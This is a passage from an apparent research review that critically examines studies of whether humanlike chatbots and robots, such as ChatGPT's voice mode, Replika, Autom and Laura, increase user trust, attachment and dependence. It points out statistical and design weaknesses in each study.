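The largest of these studies came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a way to communicate (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a kind of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Before and after the 28 days, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence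 on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, neither the voice nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each mode, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between one voice and text. So a voice probably doesn't make a large difference to emotional dependence after a month. But the study would usually have missed a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, and a before-and-after comparison can't show whether one group became dependent faster if the other had caught up by day 28.

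Kirk and colleagues did find a difference in sadness at parting, but they had changed what the AI disclosed about itself and how much interest it showed in the user, whereas Fang and colleagues mainly changed how it sounded. The contrast is some evidence that an AI's behaviour matters more than its voice, although the two trials used different models and questionnaires.

The first version of Fang's paper, from March 2025, was more favourable to voice. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users, and that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. The second finding came from comparing light users with heavy users, so it does not show that the benefit wore off during the month.

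The March result also depended on how the researchers handled the amount of use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper that also covers ordinary ChatGPT use, reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". Controlling for duration can produce an apparent benefit where none exists, because people decide how long to talk *after* the researchers have assigned them a design.

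Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, lonelier people talk for longer, and voice adds two minutes to everyone's daily conversation. A person with a loneliness score of 10 who talks for 10 minutes in the text group would talk for 12 in the voice group. The voice users who talk for 10 minutes would have a score of 8. A researcher who compares people with equal talking time would therefore find the voice users two points less lonely, even though voice changed nobody's loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the October finding.

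### Why heavy use is not a randomised cause

By the end of the month, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the extra use may not have caused these outcomes.

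Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier by the fourth. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not account for the breakup, because it came later. In its summary of the research, the MIT Media Lab describes the links with heavier use as "not causal". It also reports that people who had a stronger tendency to become attached or who saw the AI as a friend were more likely to have bad outcomes. Either trait could also lead a person to talk for longer.

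Chatbot use and emotional isolation may affect each other. 404 Media describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people in which chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation and isolation predicted later chatbot use, with small effects of similar size. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use chatbots, for instance by limiting some people to 5 minutes a day and others to 30.

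### Replika or word games

Everyone in Fang's trial used a chatbot, so the slight average drops in loneliness and in contact with other people over the month might have happened without one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) make this criticism in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. In their own trial, they randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or, as a comparison group, to play New York Times word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days.

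Both groups did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 people finished. This is weak evidence of how much they liked it, because the researchers checked daily screenshots and paid a bonus of up to $10 a week for regular use. Overall, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health, or how people thought the task affected their relationships.

Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But participants reported only whether they wanted "someone to talk to", support or company at that moment, so someone looking forward to the next chat with Replika could have given the same answers.

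Four weeks after the trial, when nobody was paying them to continue, the researchers asked who had kept going:

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up survey | 65 of 78 | 65 of 77 |
| Continued after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Stopped within two weeks | 8 | 11 |
| Stopped after three to four weeks | 0 | 3 |
| Still going | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Nearly three times as many people continued with the word games as with Replika. The games would still lead, 52% to 35%, even if all 13 Replika users who skipped the survey had continued and all 12 players who skipped it had stopped. Among those who continued at all, the share still going did not differ significantly between the groups. Among everyone who answered, however, 40% of the games group and 9% of the Replika group were still going, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

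*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this result as complicating the view that AI companions are inherently addictive. That seems right, within limits, since three weeks of daily conversation with a product built for friendship did not leave most people wanting more of it. The result also concerns behaviour, though self-reported, whereas Kirk's participants said only that they were more likely to seek an AI's company in future.

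The comparison with Wordle does not isolate the effect of humanlike design. Wordle offers one puzzle a day, takes a few minutes, and gives friends something to compare, and some participants may have played it before the trial. Playing a puzzle out of habit is also very different from needing it for comfort. To learn what Replika's humanlike cues add, researchers would have to compare it with a plain chatbot.

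A small group could also have become strongly attached without changing the average much. Six of the 65 people were still using Replika, and with a sample this small the true share could be between about 4% and 19%. That share could amount to a great many people for a product with millions of users. The survey did not establish whether these six depended on Replika or just opened it now and then.

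Earlier studies differ on whether people tire of a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older social chatbot, over three weeks. Participants liked it less over time and told it less about themselves. Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 recent Replika users for 12 weeks and found that relationships formed gradually. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in 2025, 89 people had daily social or emotional conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. They became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Mitsuku may have done worst because the later chatbots had better language models. Choice may also matter, because Skjuve's participants had chosen to use Replika, whereas Guingrich and Graziano's were randomly assigned.

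A chatbot can also be supportive without meeting the need for company that is supposed to draw people back. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* compared the effects of a peer and a chatbot on 296 first-semester university students over two weeks. According to 404 Media's 2026 report on the trial, only texting with another person had a significant effect on loneliness.

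### Does anthropomorphism explain who is affected?

Guingrich and Graziano also looked at why some people reported a stronger effect than others. Participants who wanted company more on day 1 went on to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger, usually positive effect on their social lives (0.52). In a mediation analysis, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for an estimated little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

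The study did not randomly assign people to want company or to see Replika as humanlike, so these correlations do not demonstrate a mechanism. Some players attributed mental qualities even to the word games, and those who did so more also reported a larger social effect. In the mediation analysis, the link between these two ratings was as strong for the games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). Attributing a mind to a word game seems unlikely to change anyone's friendships, so some people probably just give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about.

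The other step, from wanting company to anthropomorphism, does seem specific to the chatbot. Wanting company predicted anthropomorphism of Replika (0.40) but barely predicted it for the games (0.07), and chance would not easily produce a difference that large. This supports Epley and colleagues' idea that a need for company makes people see a machine that can talk as more human.

Loneliness, however, did not predict anthropomorphism (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that anthropomorphism depends instead on the motivation to seek contact, which people who have been lonely for a long time may have lost. If so, a developer who screens for loneliness could miss the users who respond most to a humanlike design. The 31 Replika users with the most signs of psychological vulnerability, such as low self-esteem and mental health problems, did not report larger social effects than the other 47,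 although a comparison this small can only detect fairly large differences.

It is less clear whether people's social lives changed. Anthropomorphism predicted how much people *thought* Replika had affected their relationships, but not their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health. These results also don't concern dependence. Only 14 people went on using Replika, too few to show whether they were the ones who had found it most humanlike.

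### A plain chatbot for people who already had a companion

Hwang and colleagues instead studied people who already used Replika or Character.AI. Participants first rated their own AI companion on 22 measures, including how humanlike it was and how troubled they would be without it. Then 110 of them began weekly conversations with "Study Bot", a text chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and rated the bot on the same measures after each conversation.

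The researchers call Study Bot "generic" and "design-agnostic", and it had no face, voice or invented personality. Its behaviour was less plain than its appearance, because its instructions described it as an AI companion that listens when users share their stories, and it could draw on conversations from earlier weeks.

The table shows how many points higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot on six of the measures. Tolerance means needing more and more of an activity to get the same effect.

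| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Tolerance | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Relationship intensity | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On most measures, Study Bot began fairly close to the companion, fell behind in week 2 and recovered from week 3 onward. Hwang and colleagues report that 16 of the 22 measures "converged". They conclude that a few conversations with a plain chatbot can produce the kind of relationship people have with their own companion. If they are right, humanlike design might change only how fast users become dependent, not how dependent they eventually become.

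Study Bot differed significantly from people's own companions on 8 measures in week 1, 18 in week 2, 16 in week 3 and 9 in week 4. By that count, it was no closer to them at the end of the month than at the beginning. The apparent convergence is mostly a recovery from week 2, when they differed on the most measures.

Participants probably carried over habits from their own companions. On every measure, their ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot. After one conversation they knew little about Study Bot, so they may have assumed it would be much like their companion and been disappointed a week later. Some people may also give high ratings to any chatbot. Either way, the study cannot show how a plain chatbot would affect someone who has never had an AI companion.

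A second problem is that Hwang and colleagues treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the ratings were the same. The gap in engagement was 0.28 points in week 4, as it was in week 1. It was non-significant because of a correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, the plausible range is about 0.04 to 0.52 points, which excludes zero. Showing that the ratings were practically the same would have required an equivalence test like the one Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used.

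The projected meeting points are weaker still. For each measure, Hwang and colleagues fitted a parabola to the gap between Study Bot and the user's own companion. For anthropomorphism it was

gap = 1.381 − 1.140t + 0.162t²

where t is the time point and a negative gap means that Study Bot scored lower. They then solved for the time at which the gap would be zero. Most of the answers fell between 5 and 8, which they took to mean two to four more conversations. But a parabola that has turned upwards keeps rising ever faster. At t = 8, this one has people rating Study Bot 2.6 points *more* humanlike than their own companion. Four weekly ratings can show that a gap has begun to narrow, but they cannot show where the narrowing will stop.

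The label "converged within study period" is misleading too, because it refers to when the curve turned, not when the ratings met. Relationship intensity, a measure of how unique and irreplaceable the AI seems, has this label, but in week 4 people still rated their own companion 0.81 points higher.

Dropout probably doesn't explain all of the recovery. The number of participants fell from 110 to 95, then 91, then 84, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people who engaged less with Study Bot were more likely to leave. Their departure would narrow the gap in anthropomorphism even if nobody changed their mind. But only 11 people left between weeks 2 and 4. For dropout alone to shrink the gap from 0.67 to 0.27, those 11 would have needed an average gap of about 3.7 points, which is implausibly large.

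The gap hardly changed for withdrawal, the measure closest to emotional dependence. In every week, participants expected to be more restless or troubled without their own companion than without Study Bot, by about two-thirds of a point. One possible explanation is that humanlike design raises the level of dependence users eventually reach. Participants had also chosen their own companions, and many had used them for more than a month, while they had at most four conversations with Study Bot. Either of these differences could produce the gap on its own. To separate these explanations, the study would have had to randomly assign half of the participants to a Study Bot with humanlike features.

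Hwang and colleagues also argue that researchers pay too much attention to humanlike features. In an analysis that included all their measures of how people pictured their companion, only perceived agency (the capacity to plan, remember and exercise self-control) consistently predicted a sense of social connection with it. But crediting a chatbot with self-control is itself a way of attributing human qualities to it, so the finding is more about which attributions matter than about whether they matter. It is also hard to isolate one cause. The researchers tested 840 possible chains leading from people's picture of the companion to its psychological impact, and nearly all were significant, which could be because general fondness for the companion raised all the ratings at once.

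### A coaching chatbot with more or less empathy

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) varied one humanlike cue, empathy, in a chatbot that coached people to be more physically active for six weeks. The chatbot had an empathetic, a standard and a non-empathetic version. Empathy did not consistently change participants' opinions of the chatbot. They trusted the empathetic version more, but they may have found it slightly less helpful for relieving stress than the non-empathetic one (p = 0.089). Opinions of the chatbot tended to improve modestly with repeated use.

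Eighteen people did not finish the six weeks. Nine of them last talked with the non-empathetic version, six with the standard one and three with the empathetic one. If the three versions were equally common, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five, so it is only weak evidence that empathy keeps people from leaving.

If the hint is right, the people who most disliked the unempathetic coach would have stopped rating it, which could help explain why the ratings barely differed.

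## Studies of social robots

Researchers have studied humanlike design in robots for longer than in today's chatbots, and have published enough experiments to combine. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 people. They use "anthropomorphism" to mean the robot's humanlike design, such as a face, a voice or gestures, and not the user's response to it.

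Studies use different questionnaires and tasks, so a meta-analysis has to convert their results to a common scale. The scale here is d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts each d to a percentage, which would be 50 if humanlike design made no difference.

| Outcome | d | Share of plain-robot users whom the average humanlike-robot user outscores |
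|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.73 | 77% |
| Behaviour | 0.32 | 63% |
| All outcomes, when only the robot's description was humanlike | 0.05 | 52% |

The effect on trust is more than twice the effect on behaviour, and Roesler and colleagues found no reliable gain in how well people performed tasks with the robot. Behaviour also covers more than reliance, because people can talk to a robot for longer or treat it more kindly without taking its advice. The pooled figures therefore support the claim that humanlike robots win more trust, but are much weaker evidence that people depend on them more.

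Describing an otherwise unchanged machine in humanlike terms, such as with a name and a life story, had almost no effect. Similarly, in Reani and colleagues' experiment on financial advisers, calling the adviser David instead of "bot#156" barely changed how humanlike it seemed. Calling the pharmacy's assistant Maya would probably achieve little if the developers changed nothing else.

The averages hide large differences between studies. If, for example, the true effect averaged 0.5 across settings with a standard deviation of 0.5, humanlike design would have a negative effect in about one setting in six. In the meta-analysis, it helped consistently when the robot had a social job, such as keeping someone company, but not when it had an industrial one. This may be because a face and a voice are part of a companion robot's job, whereas a worker beside a robot arm mainly needs to know where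 the arm will move next.

*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021) reports two experiments that help separate the effects of a robot's looks from those of its conduct. One varied the robot's competence and the other its warmth, and both also varied its humanlike design cues. Competence and warmth both increased trust, and the design cues did not alter either effect. Trust was more strongly linked to the robot's apparent competence or warmth among people who perceived it as more humanlike. But the researchers did not assign those perceptions, so the stronger link could reflect differences between the people.

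### A diet coach with a head and eyes

A pooled average can't show what happens after the first meeting. Kidd and Breazeal (2008), in *Robots at Home*, gave 45 people who wanted to lose weight one of three ways to record their food and exercise at home. One group received Autom, a small countertop robot that turned its head and eyes towards the user, spoke aloud and had a touch screen. Another received a computer with the same touch screen and software. It displayed the same advice and small talk but had no eyes or voice. The third group received a paper log.

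The researchers asked everyone to use their system at least once a day for four weeks, then offered them two more.

| | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of use | 50.6 days | 36.2 days | 26.7 days |
| Average body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

People kept using the robot 40% longer than the computer, a statistically significant difference. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that humanlike cues can prolong reliance, because the study measured what people did at home, and the robot and the computer used the same words. But the test statistics imply that the main analysis covered only 33 of the 45 participants, or about 11 per group.

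The robot's average is longer than the six weeks of the study because people kept using it after the study ended. Their total use therefore depended partly on how soon a researcher came for the final visit. If the robots stayed in people's homes longer than the computers did, some of the robot's lead would be due to scheduling.

Longer use did not lead to more weight loss. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they expected persistence to produce more weight loss only over a much longer period. One person in the robot group gained ten pounds. Without that person, the group's average loss rises to 3.2%, which is still not significantly different from that of the other groups.

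The robot's users also reported a closer relationship with it than the computer's users did with the computer. The researchers measured this with the Working Alliance Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire about how far client and therapist trust each other and share a goal. On a scale from 0 (strong agreement with its statements) to 600 (strong disagreement), the robot scored 68 and the computer 234. But Autom asked its users these questions itself, two a day. In the Stanford politeness experiment, people rated a computer more highly when they answered on that same computer, and they might well be even politer to a robot that is looking at them. The robot also did better on the paper questionnaire at the end of the study, which avoids this problem.

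Kidd and Breazeal report that many participants did not want to give the robot up. They might have become emotionally dependent on it, or they might only have found it useful. The study also does not show whether the robot prevented people from quitting or only delayed it. To find out, Kidd and Breazeal would have had to leave all three systems in place until use levelled off.

### An exercise adviser with and without a friendly manner

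Autom and the computer used the same words but differed in body, gaze and voice. Three years earlier, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard had instead varied the manner of an exercise adviser, Laura, while everyone who met her saw the same figure. Laura was an animated woman on a computer screen with a synthetic voice.

The relational Laura made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy, brought up earlier conversations and appeared to move closer to the user. The plain Laura gave the same exercise advice without these behaviours. A control group had only the progress charts and reading material that everyone received. Of the 101 people who started, 89 completed the 30 days. Participants with either version of Laura talked to her for about ten minutes a day. They chose their replies from menus, so the software did not have to interpret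 open-ended speech.

One part of the Working Alliance Inventory measures liking and trust on a scale from 1 to 7. On day 7, the relational Laura scored 4.51 on this part and the plain one 4.30. By day 27, the scores were 4.64 and 4.33. Most of the gap had therefore formed within a week, and its growth of 0.10 points over the next three weeks could easily be due to chance.

Even the existence of this gap is less certain than the paper suggests. Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The paper reports t values of 1.75 and 2.26, but an ordinary comparison using its published averages and standard deviations, with about 30 people per group, would give about 0.9 and 1.2. Neither is close to significant. An adjustment for some other variable might explain the discrepancy.

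There is better evidence that people wanted to continue with the relational Laura. On day 30, they wanted to keep working with her more than users of the plain version did, by about half a standard deviation. Two weeks after the sessions stopped, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. At the last session, 69% of the relational group chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", compared with 35% of the other group. But that choice took one click, and after a month of chatty exchanges people had learned that chatty replies were normal. The pleas from three people to leave the system running are more telling. All three had used the relational version, and they made up about one in ten of that group.

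None of this changed how much people exercised. In the final days of the programme, users of the relational Laura averaged 39 minutes of moderate activity a day, users of the plain one 41, and the control group 39. The relational group also took slightly fewer steps than the plain group. Many participants were already active when they joined, which left little room for improvement. Among the less active participants, users of either Laura met the exercise goal more often in the last week than the control group did. A talking adviser may therefore have helped them, but a friendly manner added no detectable benefit. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest one.

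After the sessions stopped, all three groups exercised less. People met the exercise goal on about 2.6 fewer days a week with the relational Laura, 2.4 fewer with the plain one and 2.2 fewer in the control group. Since the control group, which had no Laura, declined nearly as much, the end of the daily record-keeping is a likelier cause than reliance on her.

### Three conversations in 45 minutes

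Neither study measured users often enough to show how a bond grows. In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) took three measurements, but all during a single visit of about 45 minutes to a laboratory at Delft University of Technology. They distinguished cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the belief that it cares. Psychologists who study human relationships have long argued that cognitive trust comes first and affective trust develops as people get to know each other.

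Forty people, most of them students or recent graduates, each had three conversations of four to five minutes with a robot called Navel. In each conversation, the person described a personal concern and drew a card from a supposed fortune-telling deck, and Navel explained how the card's symbols might apply to that concern. For half the participants, Navel had a lively face, spoke warmly, used their names and referred to earlier topics. For the others, it kept a neutral face and an impersonal tone.

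Affective trust averaged 5.07 with the warm robot and 4.36 with the neutral one. Six people who met the neutral robot said it seemed too "official". The difference in cognitive trust was smaller, 4.63 with the warm robot and 4.30 with the neutral one, and could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

Across both groups, affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. Ning and colleagues conclude that affective trust develops more slowly. That may be true, but they did not directly test whether the two kinds of trust grew at different rates, and one rise can be significant while a similar one narrowly misses significance. Everyone also saw the same cards in the same order, so affective trust may have risen because the third card was a better prompt for conversation.

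Ning and colleagues found no sign that affective trust grew faster with the warm robot (p = 0.17). The warm robot seems to have gained most of its advantage in the first five minutes. Similarly, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the gap in seeing the AI as a friend had formed by the first weekly measurement. Ning and colleagues' experiment had only 20 people per group, so it could have detected only a large difference in pace. It measured trust entirely by questionnaire, so it provides no evidence about reliance.

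### Novelty and abandonment

A new robot attracts attention partly because it is new. Researchers call this the novelty effect, and it can make early use a misleading guide to later use. A simple model treats the use of a device as the sum of curiosity, which fades, and habit, which grows:

U(t) = N·exp(−mt) + A(1 − exp(−kt))

U(t) is minutes of use on day t. N is how many of those minutes come from curiosity at the start, and m is how fast curiosity fades. A and k are the ceiling and speed of the habit, as in the earlier equation for dependence. Suppose a household has two invented devices, and for both, curiosity fades at 0.10 a day and the habit grows at 0.05 a day. A talking robot causes a lot of curiosity (N = 30) but only a small habit (A = 5), while a plain device causes little curiosity (N = 5) but a larger habit (A = 10). On day 7, the household spends 16 minutes with the robot and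 5 with the plain device. By day 28, it spends 6 minutes with the robot and 8 with the plain device, and by day 90, it spends 5 and 10.

If A is close to zero, the household stops using the robot once the curiosity is gone. A one-week trial could easily miss this, because the household would still be using the robot for about 15 minutes on day 7.

Few studies of home robots have lasted long enough to show how people use them after the novelty wears off. Sung, Christensen and Grinter wrote in *Robots in the Wild* that researchers had long recognised novelty effects but knew little about what happens in homes afterwards. They gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households and followed them for six months, making 149 home visits. The Roomba is a useful comparison because it has no face and doesn't talk, so clean floors are enough to explain why a household still runs one after six months. A companion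 robot does no such chore, so people have little reason to keep switching it on if they tire of its company.

Much of what people tire of seems to be repetition. Bickmore and Picard had written varied scripts for Laura, yet most of the people they interviewed found her repetitive at some point in the month. This annoyed them, and a few said it made them less keen to exercise. One had been highly motivated while every response seemed new, but lost interest after learning to predict what Laura would say. Bickmore and Picard also mention the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. They assume it did well in short tests before its release, but many users came to loathe it.

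Kidd and Breazeal designed their software so that two conversations were very unlikely to be identical, which may help to explain why people used Autom for so long. The silent computer had the same varied text, but its users stopped about two weeks earlier, so the robot's body, gaze and voice also seem to have prolonged use. It is hard to say whether this effect came from novelty. A robot on the kitchen counter was rare in 2008, and the novelty of owning one could perhaps last for seven weeks.

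### Following a robot that had just made a mistake

In the best-known example of over-reliance on a robot, people came to over-rely on it within a few minutes. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led volunteers to a meeting room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

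All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it fail. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) gives a larger count, which appears to include some follow-up tests. Of 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), some people obeyed even when the robot directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

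The experiment doesn't show that humanlike design caused this, because the researchers varied how well the robot performed, not how human it looked. The robot was a brightly coloured machine with red lights and "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Its only humanlike feature was its white "arms", which had a practical use as pointers. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations*, showed 192 people videos of six robot designs and asked what each robot's instructions meant. People understood a robot with two arms and a changing display 76% of the time, and one with only a fixed sign 18% of the time. They could read the display only from nearby, but the arms also worked at a distance.

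Other explanations fit the evacuation better. Many participants never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Some thought the smoke was part of an experiment or did not feel in danger. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure in an emergency, and its label may have helped, since it described the skill people needed. In simulated evacuations on a computer screen, by contrast, a single failure cut the share of people who followed the robot by about half. The physical setting evidently mattered a good deal, but the simulations differed from the real building in too many ways to show which part of the setting was responsible.

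Wagner's account also gives two reasons for caution about measuring trust with questionnaires. After the evacuation, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, so they seem to have inferred their trust from what they had just done. In an on-screen maze with a cash bonus for speed, people reported less trust in a robot that had guided them badly, but many kept following it because they thought poor guidance was better than none.

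A later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), did vary how humanlike the robot was. Participants tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. People changed their identifications in response to every version of the robot, and they trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one. Humanlike design seems to have slightly increased an over-reliance that was present without it.

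### From robots to chatbots

Holbrook and colleagues also compared a humanlike robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen, and having a physical body made no difference to how much people trusted its advice. This is the best reason to think that findings about robots' advice also apply to chatbots. The experiment with Laura also supports this, since she existed only on a screen and people still wanted more of her company when she was friendly.

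Findings about how long people keep using a robot may not apply as readily to chatbots. Autom sat on the counter, where its owner saw it every day. A chatbot is easy to forget among the other apps on a phone, but it is also available in bed, on the bus and at work. People leave a home robot in a corner once it bores them, but those who tire of a chatbot's company may still open it to draft an email and begin chatting again.

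The size of the effects probably doesn't transfer to chatbots either. The plain robot in an experiment may be a silent machine on wheels, and adding a face and a voice changes it a great deal. A plain chatbot already converses fluently, so adding warmth and a name changes it much less. This may be why the robot studies show a large average effect on trust while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found none for a chatbot.

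Chatbots built on language models also don't run out of scripted lines after three weeks, which was the limitation that annoyed Laura's users most. Because people so often got bored with older robots and characters, studies of them could make humanlike chatbots look safer than they are. New wording doesn't prevent boredom altogether. Ratings of the warm AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial still fell as people got used to its manner, but those people could not predict its next sentence, and by the end of the month they were sadder to part with it.

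## Data from companion apps and everyday chatbot use

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own chatbot and use it as much as they like, for anywhere from one evening to several years. Records of ordinary use can therefore reveal rare or slow-growing kinds of dependence that a month-long trial would miss. They are much less useful for showing whether humanlike design causes dependence, because people who want a friend can choose a product that acts like one.

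### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed ordinary ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. To protect privacy, they had a language model check the conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "sweetie". The full paper reports over 3 million conversations, while the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website reports over 4 million. The discrepancy hardly matters because the main results are proportions.

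The researchers focused on "power users" of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud in real time. Power users were those who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Every sign was more common in their conversations than in those of randomly chosen voice users, and some were more than twice as common. But of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

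An average would hide this pattern almost completely. However, the signs do not measure dependence directly. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for a week about a parent's death would show many of them without needing the chatbot afterwards.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. About half of the group had at least 14 days of use, and for each of these users they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained each sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users had lines that sloped upwards. Emotional use might therefore have already settled in most heavy users while still growing in a few.

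The problem with this reading is that people entered the group on one of their heaviest days. If that day fell in a bad week, their emotional use would probably have dropped later even if their dependence hadn't changed. The rising lines are also hard to interpret because, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, events in people's lives could explain them as easily as anything ChatGPT did.

They also compared voice with text in a separate set of 398,707 conversations, where most signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice. But in Fang and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot's text replies contained the signs more often than its spoken ones did. Much of the gap in ordinary use probably arose because people chose voice for more personal conversations, so it is weak evidence that a humanlike voice draws out emotion.

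One result from the trial does suggest that an engaging voice matters for a minority of users. Among the tenth of participants who spent the most time using ChatGPT, the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common version. But this group had only about 98 people spread over nine versions, so the result could be due to chance.

Power users differed less from other voice users in a survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users than they did in the conversations. They were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. It would have missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and they may have been the most attached.

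### From 0.15% to a number of people

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was looking for attachment that came at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. According to Platformer, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

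The true number could be much lower or much higher. OpenAI warns that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and false alarms matter a lot when a condition is rare. If one user in 1,000 is really attached in this sense, a system that detects 75% of them but also wrongly flags 0.075% of everyone else would flag 0.15% of all users, and half of those would be false alarms. A system that missed most real cases could also flag 0.15%.

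A weekly figure also does not show what share of people ever become dependent. If the same people are attached all year, the yearly share is 0.15%. If a typical episode lasts four weeks and nobody has more than one, about 2% of users would have one during the year. To tell which case is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to follow individual users and publish how long their episodes last.

The company also reported that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses to emotional reliance by about 80%. It had trained the model to encourage contact with other people, for instance by telling a user that it was there to add to human company, not replace it. The 80% figure describes the chatbot's behaviour, and OpenAI did not report whether users became less attached, which would have tested the design change directly.

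Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional purposes vary with what researchers count. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A 2026 poll found that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection. Both figures can be accurate, because someone who asks once about a breakup and fifty times about spreadsheets is included in the poll's 27% but barely affects the share of messages.

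### How quickly people report a bond

Skjuve and colleagues' studies of Replika are among the few that describe how such a bond develops. They first interviewed 18 people who already considered Replika a friend. Most of these friendships had begun superficially, out of curiosity, and deepened as users came to trust the chatbot and tell it more about themselves. Because people can misremember how a relationship started, the researchers then interviewed 25 newer users over 12 weeks. Those relationships also formed gradually, broadly as psychologists would expect of friendships between people.

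Emotional *use* can start much sooner. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, writes that many people who use general-purpose chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, often without intending to. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers in her article think unhealthy attachment then develops gradually over repeated conversations. If so, a person's first emotional conversation is a poor predictor of how dependent they will become.

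None of this shows that humanlike cues speed up the process. Everyone in Skjuve's studies used Replika, a very humanlike product, so there was no comparison with a less humanlike one.

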